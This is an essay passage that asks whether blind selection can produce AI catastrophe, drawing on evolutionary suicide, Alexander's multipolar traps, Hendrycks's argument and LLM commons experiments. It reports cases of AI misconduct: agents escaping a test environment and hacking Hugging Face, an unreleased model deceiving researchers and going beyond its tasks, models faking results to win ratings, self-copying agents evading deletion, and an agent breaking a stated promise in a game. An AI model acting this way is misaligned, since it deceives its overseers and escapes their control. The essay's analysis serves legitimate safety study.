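In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied similar reasoning to human societies. He described what he called multipolar traps, in which people compete for one thing and some find that they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who do so win, and the rest must follow or drop out. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but all have lost what they sacrificed. The trees that outgrow each other are in the same kind of trap. One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats who enjoy making art. Once the island is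 full, rats that give up art to search for food leave more young, until no artists remain.

Here "without desire" means only that no participant wants the outcome. The rats still have desires, as do the companies and governments in Alexander's other examples. Such cases show that a group can bring about a disaster that no member wants, but not that a disaster can happen without any wants at all, which the argument requires.

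Kristian Rönn, a Swedish entrepreneur who now runs a company that tracks AI chips, draws the broadest conclusions. His book *The Darwinian Trap* is about "Darwinian demons", which he defined in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), as selection pressures that make agents behave in ways that are bad for others. His examples include predators, cancer cells and companies that pollute for short-term profit. *Darwinian traps and existential risks*, his summary of the first part of the book, traces nuclear weapons and the race to build superintelligent AI to the same kind of pressure.

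Some of the supporting examples are weak. Rönn's *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation* counts bacteria that poison their medium among observed cases of evolutionary suicide, although no trait spread in those cultures. Yudkowsky has written that when a biologist selected beetles for small populations, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae. Carlsmith reports in *Deep atheism and AI risk* that he could not find this result in the paper Yudkowsky cites. The argument needs neither example, and both make selection-driven disasters look better documented than they are.

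### Possible, likely, or likely for AI

The biology strongly supports the conclusion that a mindless process *can* cause a catastrophe. One example is enough to show this, and in the *Myxococcus* experiment a culture died out.

A more ambitious conclusion is that catastrophe is *likely* under certain conditions. The models and experiments suggest four: individuals gain from something that damages what they all depend on, they keep gaining as the damage grows, nothing restrains them in time, and no newcomers arrive from outside to replace the losses. When all four hold, extinction can be nearly certain, as it was for the caged mosquitoes that received the engineered gene drive.

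The prediction is much less certain when one condition fails or the details change. A driving chromosome has apparently stayed stable in wild flies for decades, and some of the *Myxococcus* mixtures survived the same treatment that killed others. No one knows how often all the conditions occur together in nature, so the biology doesn't show that selection is likely to destroy a given population.

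Rönn imagines 10 billion sealed rooms, each with its own ecosystem, in which a gene for reckless consumption sometimes appears and kills everything in the room. If life dies out in one-sixth of the surviving rooms each generation, about one room still has life after 126 generations. Its inhabitants would see a long, unbroken history and conclude that life was secure. Rönn infers that we can't judge how fragile life is from its long history on Earth.

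Rönn is right that survival is poor evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either. The inhabitants of a single room would see the same history whether or not other rooms had died. He accepts that he doesn't know whether life is as fragile as his hypothesis suggests. When asked for the best argument against it, he said that one reckless mutant would struggle to kill every form of life once life had become diverse, and that the survivors would then settle into a new balance.

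Concluding that AI in particular is dangerous requires the further premise that AI systems, or the companies and governments that build them, meet similar conditions. Biology can suggest what to look for, but finding out whether the conditions hold means studying AI.

### What does optimization add to an asteroid?

An asteroid or an earthquake can also kill many people without wanting to. If the argument shows only that mindless things can be deadly, nobody disputes it. People who say that AI would need real goals to be dangerous presumably mean that, without goals, nothing would steer it towards disaster.

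Selection is a better reply to them than an asteroid, because selection steers. *An Alien God* notes that selection, unlike mutation, is not random. Many small steps in the same direction can add up to something that chance would almost never produce. In the body-size model, each mutant is only slightly larger than its neighbours, yet the population moves from safety to the edge of extinction.

Selection also undoes corrections, whereas a deflected asteroid stays deflected. If a manager removed the largest animals from the population in the body-size model, selection would favour larger bodies again as soon as the culling stopped. Selection can also produce ways round a defence, as it did when primate transposons evolved to escape a protein that blocked them.

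*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, an essay on why civilizations might tend to die out, calls this kind of influence a pressure rather than a mere risk. The danger returns when people stop resisting it, and those who resist lose ground to those who don't. The essay illustrates this with a monster that will wake in 200 years and destroy humanity unless people spend a large but affordable amount on stopping it. A leader who pays for the defence has less to spend on economic growth or an army, and may lose power to one who doesn't.

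The monster is like an asteroid detected long before impact. It isn't optimizing anything, but the people who should be preparing for it are competing with each other, and that competition causes the trouble. Optimization can therefore weaken the response to a disaster it didn't cause.

Another part of the essay applies to any repeated risk, such as asteroid impacts, whether or not optimization is involved. A civilization with a constant 1% risk of extinction per century has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 100,000. The essay's author warns that the full model could easily be wrong and says that it isn't about AI.

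The essay also concedes that competition can favour preparation if disasters are frequent and mild. Immune systems evolved because infections are common and many animals survive them. For a similar reason, the fatal antlers in Kokko and Brooks's example rarely took over when catastrophes came often. Selection can therefore push towards safety as persistently as towards danger. Its outcome depends less on luck than an asteroid strike does, but need not be bad.

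### Destroying oneself and destroying others

Evolutionary suicide destroys the population that is evolving. People who worry about AI mostly fear that it will harm humans, and an AI system that wiped out humanity might be unharmed, so the analogy seems to concern the wrong victim.

How serious this is depends on what the evolving population is. If it is the companies or countries competing to build AI, people belong to it and could be ruined by their own competition, much like the trees. People are outside it if the population is AI systems competing with one another. Rönn's demons cover both cases. He agreed when his interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that a predator can harm its prey and still benefit its own kind in the long run.

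Many organisms harm bystanders. The cuckoo chick destroys another bird's eggs and thrives. Rönn's largest example is the rise of oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago. Cyanobacteria released it as a waste product of photosynthesis, and it was poisonous to many of the organisms then alive. How many it killed is uncertain, because microbes of that age left few fossils. Rönn offers similar explanations, which he labels as hypotheses, for several later mass extinctions. In one, early land plants may have helped to cause an ice age by speeding up the breakdown of rocks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air.

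Harm to bystanders needs fewer special conditions than self-destruction. A trait that damages its own population sooner or later damages the individuals that carry it, and selection can then stop favoring it. Most of the brakes in the previous section work this way, through harm to the individual, its relatives or its species. Oxygen killed other microbes but didn't poison the cyanobacteria that released it, so those deaths didn't lead selection to reduce its release. The objection therefore counts against evolutionary suicide as a model for AI wiping out people, but not against the claim that danger needs no desire, which harm to others supports at least as well as self-destruction does.

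A bystander is often protected because the other party needs it. A virus that kills its host too quickly has less time to spread. Rönn says that even the most oppressive governments have had to look after their population to some extent, because they depended on its labour. If AI did the work instead, they would have less reason to. Alexander describes a coffee plantation that has to treat its workers tolerably well until someone invents a robot that can pick coffee.

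The pathogens in Boldin and Kisdi's models destroy their hosts despite depending on them entirely, so being needed doesn't guarantee safety. Something an optimizer doesn't need can also go unharmed. A mutation that improves a robin's song does nothing to the snails in the same garden. Rönn therefore goes too far in writing that, in a world of limited resources, optimizing for one thing while being indifferent to another means working against the other by default. Indifference is dangerous to bystanders when the optimizer uses something they need or produces something that harms them, and the harm tends to grow with the scale of the optimizer's activity.

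### Would foresight help?

Rönn compares selection to someone who can feel the slope of the ground but can't see ahead. If this blindness causes the disasters, a system that can predict the results of its actions might avoid them. *The Selfish Machine*, which discusses whether AI systems could evolve by natural selection, identifies blind versus guided selection as the most important difference between biological and AI evolution. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes Dennett's comparison of a termite mound with Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Familia, the basilica in Barcelona. The two look alike, but only the basilica had a designer who planned it in advance.

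Foresight clearly helps when one party controls the outcome. A farmer who owns a whole pasture and sees that the grass is running out will sell some of the cattle. It helps much less when the outcome depends on competitors, as the forest shows. Take the earlier figures for trees of 10 and 11 metres, and suppose that a 10-metre tree among 11-metre neighbours captures only 90 units of energy, which leaves 50 for seed. A tree that could choose its height would then have these amounts left for seed:

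| Its choice | If its neighbours stay at 10 metres | If its neighbours grow to 11 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 10 metres | 60 | 50 |
| Grow to 11 metres | 66 | 56 |

Growing is better for the tree whatever its neighbours do, so even a tree that foresaw the whole forest going from 60 to 56 would still grow. In Alexander's example, rat scientists warn that the island's nuts are running out, but any group that eats less loses out to groups that don't. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* makes the same point about people. Someone who correctly predicts a great change in ten years' time and spends money preparing for it may be overtaken in the first nine years by rivals who spend theirs on winning now.

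People, unlike trees, can foresee why they need limits and agree on them. Alexander discusses laws, social codes and industry agreements that work like this, and Rönn puts his hopes in better global governance. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* criticizes Alexander for seeming to assume that people are 100% selfish, and suggests that the outcome would change if they were only 95% selfish. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, also resists the conclusion that the world must always work this way.

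In the forest, a little kindness would not be enough by itself. The first tree to grow gains 6 units of seed and takes 10 from its neighbours, so it would hold back only if it gave each unit they lost at least 60% of the weight of a unit it gained. If being 95% selfish means giving other people's losses a twentieth of the weight of one's own, that is far too little to hold the tree back. A small amount of goodwill may still be enough to make people vote for a rule or avoid those who break it, since doing so requires little sacrifice.

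Foresight also protects the one who has it better than it protects others. A rancher who plans ahead will keep enough cattle to breed, but may also shoot every wolf in the valley. Predicting harm leads someone to prevent it only if they care about it or would suffer from it. An AI system with excellent foresight might therefore be less likely than a bacterium to ruin itself but no less likely to ruin others.

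### Does AI risk depend on real goals?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans want to dominate rivals and amass resources because they evolved by natural selection, which is a competitive process. Pinker sees no reason why an intelligent machine should share these wants.

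The bacteria show only that a system can do great damage without wanting to dominate anyone. This doesn't refute Pinker, who doesn't say that mindless things are harmless. But to conclude that AI is safe, one would also have to rule out damage done without any wish for power.

He considers the danger that an AI system will pursue a harmless goal without regard for anything else. For example, a system meant to keep the water behind a dam at the right level might flood a town. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also assume that a machine able to rewire brains would be too stupid to understand its instructions.

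Pinker's own distinction weakens the second half of this reply. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, then understanding what people want is not the same as wanting it too. A machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still do something else, if the process that produced it had favoured that. The point about testing is stronger, but a test shows only how a system behaves under the test's conditions. The yeast cultures with cheaters looked almost as healthy as the others until an unusual dilution killed them.

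Pinker adds that an AI system could do little unless people gave it control of factories, power supplies and robots. Dennett thought they might hand over control willingly. In *The Singularity*, his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he dismissed the idea of a machine takeover as an urban legend. He worried instead about "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". Each step would make sense at the time. If a diagnostic program is more reliable than any doctor, doctors will defer to it, because overruling it risks a malpractice suit. People will then tend to overestimate what such machines understand, and to trust them with tasks they weren't designed for, while human skills decline.

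This danger from AI comes from people trusting a tool too much, so it requires neither desire in the machine nor selection. Dennett and Pinker agree that the machines don't want power, but they disagree about whether that is reassuring.

Real goals could still make the danger much worse. Yudkowsky ends *An Alien God* by saying that he likes having a creator he can outwit. Selection can't anticipate a vaccine. It can only favour resistant variants once they have appeared, and people can sometimes eradicate a disease before that happens, as they did with smallpox. A system that had goals and could plan might expect countermeasures and act before anyone tried them. Someone who believes that the worst AI disasters would require such a system can still accept all four steps of the argument, because none of them concerns which disasters would be hardest to stop.

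## Does AI development meet the conditions for selection-driven collapse?

AI development meets some of the conditions, and which ones it meets depends on what is competing. The biology suggests five things to check:

1. Variants are copied with changes that later copies inherit.
2. A variant spreads by doing better than its rivals, even if all of them are doing badly.
3. Whatever makes a variant successful damages something they all depend on.
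4. Past some threshold, the population can't recover.
5. The brakes are too weak to stop the process in time.

All five held in the *Myxococcus* cultures that cheaters drove extinct.

People who apply evolution to AI have at least three different populations in mind:

| | Models that people choose | Agents that copy themselves | Competing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied with changes? | Yes, by developers | Copied, but not yet evolving | Partly, through imitation |
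| Success against rivals? | Yes | If they compete for the same computers | Yes |
| Success damages a shared environment? | Possibly, by weakening people's judgement | Probably, by taking computing power and energy | Possibly, by cutting the time for safety work |
| Threshold? | Perhaps, if people can't do without them | Yes, if they spread faster than people delete them | Unknown |
| Weak brakes? | Only for faults that are hard to see | Yes, once they have spread | Yes, though some exist |
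| Who would be harmed? | Users and the public | Computer owners, then the public | Everyone, including the companies |

### Models that developers and users choose

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes the best-known evolutionary case for worrying about AI. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. In this sense, a lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish, and an AI system that takes over a person's job often is too.

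His first premise relies on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems differ from one another. New ones resemble old ones because developers modify earlier models, imitate their rivals or reuse the same designs and data. And people adopt some systems more widely than others.

Hendrycks then describes how selfish traits could spread. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better. An agent that a company relies on for its daily work is harder to switch off, so it will tend to outlast agents the company can easily do without. To save money, people stop checking the work of an agent that has gone months without an error. A developer who builds a well-behaved system can't prevent any of this, because others will build less scrupulous systems that outcompete it.

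Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety. As evidence, he points to the change from Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, to large language models. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but language models have abilities that surprised their developers. The comparison shows that people will give up transparency for better performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish.

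The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion, because domestic animals meet them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI models to develop, release and withdraw, and GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. AI models are therefore more like livestock than wild animals. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that this doesn't make them safe. Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

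The reply shows that selection doesn't have to favour selfishness. But breeders can select only for what they notice, and as Hendrycks points out, a system can spread by merely *appearing* useful. Suppose that an honest model completes 80 tasks out of 100 and admits that it failed at the other 20. A second model completes the same 80 and fakes the rest. Users give one point for each apparent success and subtract *p* points for each fake they catch. If they catch a fraction *q* of the fakes, the second model scores higher whenever

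*p* < (1 − *q*)/*q*

If users catch half the fakes, any penalty above 1 point favours the honest model. If they catch only a tenth, the penalty must exceed 9 points. Breeding for honesty therefore becomes harder as fakes become more convincing, even if users value honesty just as much.

Boudry and Friederich object that a model would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. But the model in this example doesn't need any aims. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a language model in use has nothing at stake, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That may be true of a single conversation, but if developers use people's ratings to train or choose the next model, a tendency to fake results can spread by earning good ratings.

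The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels drew a similar distinction between breeding and wild evolution in *Evolvable AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems whose components and learning rules could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without that control.

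Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, if a model fails dangerously once in a million uses, a test of 10,000 uses has only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. At 100 million uses a day, the model would fail this way about 100 times a day.

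Boudry answers that people bred dogs for thousands of years without understanding genes. That is true, but breeders also made mistakes, and *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. A mistake in AI could spread faster, because a new model can reach millions of users at once, while a new potato variety spreads one field at a time.

It is less clear whether successful models damage what they all depend on. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and flattering rather than domineering. It warns that such a system will confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make those beliefs more extreme. Hendrycks also expects selection to favour flattery, but disagrees about how much else will come with it. If flattery made people worse at judging AI, they would also become worse at selecting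 it, and the next models could flatter them even more. Nobody has shown that this is happening on a large scale.

A population of models could also recover from a collapse in a way that bacteria can't. If new models became so unreliable that people abandoned them, developers could bring back an older one from storage. The more worrying threshold is the point at which people could no longer switch AI systems off, which Hendrycks suggests could happen if the systems became too deeply embedded in power grids and finance.

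People and AI might also stop being separate populations. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that they could come to depend on each other so much that selection acts on them as a unit. AI that ruined its human partners would then ruin itself too, which would give some protection against collapse. But in heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, Hochberg, one of the researchers, says that such mergers have often meant a loss of autonomy, though they aren't necessarily threatening.

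### Agents that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. The population would be all the copies running without permission.

These copies would share an environment with people. According to TechRadar, the *Evolvable AI* study warns that AI and people already use the same energy, computing power and data, and that efficient self-copying systems would eventually divert resources people need to survive.

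Müller and colleagues note that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, but say this isn't yet a result of evolution. For evolution to begin, copies would also have to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Most computer viruses don't mutate, as *The Selfish Machine* notes, but an AI agent might rewrite its own code or instructions. Boudry and Friederich argue that an agent able to do this would plan its changes, so its evolution wouldn't be blind. But agents that planned carefully and spread slowly would still be outnumbered by agents that spread fast.

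The threshold is easier to define for these agents than for the other two populations. They spread if each copy leaves more than one successor on average before people delete it. Suppose that each copy makes three new ones and then stops, and that people delete 70% of the new copies before they can do the same. Each copy then leaves 0.9 successors, so 1,000 copies shrink to about 350 after ten rounds. Now suppose that one extra copy has a change that makes it slightly harder to find, so that people delete only 60% of its successors. Its line grows by 20% a round:

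| Round | Original type | Changed type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 349 | 6 | 355 |
| 22 | 98 | 55 | 154 |
| 30 | 42 | 237 | 280 |
| 40 | 15 | 1,470 | 1,485 |

For 22 rounds, the clean-up would seem to be working while selecting for copies that are harder to delete. Boudry describes the same problem with pests and bacteria in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated.

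He also offers some reassurance. Parasites almost never kill off a whole host population, and he expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down feral ones. But parasites need their hosts, whereas feral agents would need people only while people kept the computers and power supplies running.

Because removal is so uncertain, it is best to stop such agents before they start to spread. The abstract of *Evolvable AI* (reprinted by The Living Library) calls for controls on replication and for treating variants of a model like genetic material. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators need a way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need such controls.

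Müller and colleagues say that society should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that too much caution can also kill people. He blames it for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution in places that rejected nuclear power. But he supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents into the wild. Such a ban would probably affect few useful AI products, because most don't need to copy themselves without permission.

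### Companies that compete to release systems

Companies don't reproduce, but they imitate successful rivals, and those that fall behind may lose customers and investors. Copying matters less than in biology, because competition can trap companies without any inheritance, as it would the trees that could choose their height.

For AI companies, the equivalent of growing taller is releasing a more capable system sooner. Each release pressures rivals to hurry, which leaves everyone less time to find out whether the new systems are safe. A serious failure would harm both the companies, which are the population here, and the public, which is part of their environment.

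People inside the industry describe the trap in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories ask the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, the statement's key point is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that no single company can risk slowing down alone.

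Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on safety, because passengers avoid those they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers understand its inner workings less well.

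Aviation also had advantages that AI may lack. A crash is easy to see, investigators can usually find its cause, and the airline's own customers are among the victims. Above all, the industry survives each crash and can learn from it. AI companies may learn from small failures too, but not from a disaster too large to recover from. For a similar reason, selection couldn't protect Kokko and Brooks's deer from very rare catastrophes.

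Suppose a safeguard costs a company 2 units of money a year and prevents a disaster that has a 1% chance each year. The disaster would cost the company 100 units and everyone else 10,000. On average, the safeguard saves society 101 units a year but saves the company only 1, so a rival that skips it gains an advantage. Courts could make the company pay for harm to others, but a company worth 100 units can't lose more than 100. A rule that requires the safeguard in advance avoids this problem, provided someone has foreseen the danger.

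### Have developers held back?

OpenAI provides the clearest examples of restraint. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, as Seetharaman reported. In August, it slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the model's release less than four weeks later.

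OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September, it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report).

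This is good evidence that a company can give up a stronger product because of safety tests, but it wasn't a hard test of restraint. A model that deceives people and ignores its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that month, so it still had new products to sell. The evidence would be stronger if a company held back a model its customers would have loved while a rival was about to overtake it.

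The risk of losing staff can also restrain a company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, said in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused some of its work in August. Several senior safety staff had already gone. If recklessness drives away a company's best people, it harms the company itself, much as males that harass females can endanger themselves. But Freedman also said that how long such restraint lasts will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that models are safe. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and both companies kept developing new models.

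By November, doubts had grown inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees, including researchers, also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These are the views of unnamed sources and don't show what the executives will do. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

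Holding back a release may not slow the race much. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one and gain on its rivals without selling anything. The model may also cause harm inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

There is also a safety argument for continuing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness and that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd". But every company can give this reason as long as any other company continues.

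A joint limit would remove much of this pressure, because no company would have to slow down alone. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that companies worry that working together could violate competition law. It also quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Such a promise could end the kind of race that trees can't escape, but OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualifies. Companies' restraint so far has also depended mainly on each company's own judgement.

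### Humanity has no replacement

Rankin and colleagues showed that competition between species can remove the most selfish ones, because others survive to take their place. Something similar can happen among companies. When Pan Am failed, other airlines kept flying. A careless AI company could also go bankrupt while its rivals survived and learned from its mistakes, as long as the damage was limited.

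Humanity as a whole has no such protection. If there are many civilizations in the universe, the careful ones may last longest, but that wouldn't help a careless one. Dividing the world into countries helps only against disasters that stay within borders, and software crosses borders easily. Immune systems could evolve through repeated infections, but people would have to build safeguards against a civilization-ending disaster before the first one happened.

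## What have experiments with AI systems shown?

Researchers have built small societies of AI agents to see whether the agents ruin a shared resource. Other experiments copy the most successful agents and discard the rest. None of the main experiments does both, so none shows AI agents evolving until they destroy themselves. A third line of research follows a single model as it is trained to score well on a flawed measure of success.

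### Agents that share a lake

The best-known test is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five copies of a language model fish in the same lake for 12 months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

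Five agents can each take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. If each takes 12, 40 tons remain after the first month, which grow to 80. After the second month 20 tons remain, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents take all 40. Each ends up with 32 tons instead of the 120 it could have had over the year.

Piatti and colleagues also ran versions with a shared pasture and a polluted river, using the same arithmetic. Of the 13 models in their main comparison, eight never lasted the full 12 months and usually used up the resource in the first month. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 53% of runs.

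One variation resembles a mutant entering a resident population. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a sustainable catch before the researchers added a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 53% to 33%, though in some runs the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. The newcomer's greedy strategy also couldn't spread, because GovSim doesn't copy the agents that catch the most.

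Most of the failures seem to come from poor foresight. When the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much the group could take before the stock shrank, the resource lasted four months longer on average. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22% more than those that could. GovSim therefore reproduces the tragedy of the commons but not the selection behind evolutionary suicide.

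Newer models still vary widely in how long their games last. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) used a variant of GovSim in which games lasted 10.8 rounds on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 2.8 with Qwen 3.5 Flash. The rules also mattered. Games with Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted 7.8 rounds under one arrangement and 3.6 under another, labelled "dictator".

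Scarcity can lead AI agents to overuse a shared resource that they would otherwise preserve. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), groups of four agents shared an energy reserve that renews itself. Each group used one model: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. The agents were told to keep their own electricity supply going and couldn't communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when the group's demand was no higher than the reserve's maximum renewal per round. When demand was 20% above that level, the agents' early requests averaged 1.21 times what the reserve could renew. The reserve soon fell below the level at which it grows fastest, which left the same agents with less electricity in later rounds.

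The researchers also calculated that purely selfish but patient agents, who valued electricity in the next round at 95% of its value now, would have preserved the reserve. This failure therefore differs from the one in the forest, where even a tree that could foresee the outcome would grow taller. The language models behaved as if later rounds hardly mattered, although their instructions gave them reason to take those rounds into account.

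Better reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models contributed less to a common pool than other models and avoided paying to punish cheaters. In a fishing game described in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced it would catch nothing and then caught five fish. It had worked out that the others had taken none, so the total would stay below the limit of nine. The lake was safe in that round, but if agents can't rely on each other's announcements, talking will protect the resource less than it did in GovSim.

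### Agents that inherit strategies

To resemble evolution more closely, an experiment has to copy agents according to their success. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, did this with a game in which one agent can give away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent gains by keeping what it has. Donors can see how generous the recipient and its earlier partners have recently been.

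In each generation, twelve agents played 12 rounds. The richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions. Over ten generations, average resources rose in societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell in all five runs with GPT-4o, and changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The opening donation in a typical GPT-4o strategy fell from 20% in the first generation to 6% in the last.

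Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society becomes mutually selfish when its generosity is below some threshold. This would resemble an Allee threshold, with generosity in place of population density, but five runs are too few to establish that it exists.

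Much of the change may have come from the models' own tendencies rather than from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The agents also knew that only the best-performing half would survive. A society that stopped giving stayed poor but didn't die out, because the researchers kept the population at 12.

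In a second version of the experiment, a donor could punish a recipient by spending resources to take away twice that amount. Claude societies became somewhat richer, but Gemini agents overused this check on selfishness, punishing in 14% of their encounters and making their societies poorer.

Later work suggests that these results are specific to the models tested and don't carry over to other models from the same companies. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applied simulated selection to strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, another game in which each player gains by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models tested, whereas the OpenAI model in the earlier study was the least cooperative.

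We also can't infer from how cooperative a model is what selection among agents would favour. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared language models with a simulation in which players imitate those who earn more. As the stakes rose, selection in the simulation grew stronger until players who always cheat had almost completely taken over, while the language models' behaviour moved in the opposite direction.

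The experiment closest to blind selection is a simulated market. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts, or written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a randomly reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents didn't know how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt, and without memory or feedback they couldn't plan around the rules.

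Every answer earned 100 units of money. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, mistakes were free, but each token (a word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote cost 1 unit. A third group had no market, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version:

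| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, first round | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Nothing in the second market rewarded wrong answers. Accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote out less of their working also made more mistakes. The comparison with the third group shows that random rewording of prompts didn't cause the collapse. Rewording alone seemed to improve accuracy, although this could be due to chance.

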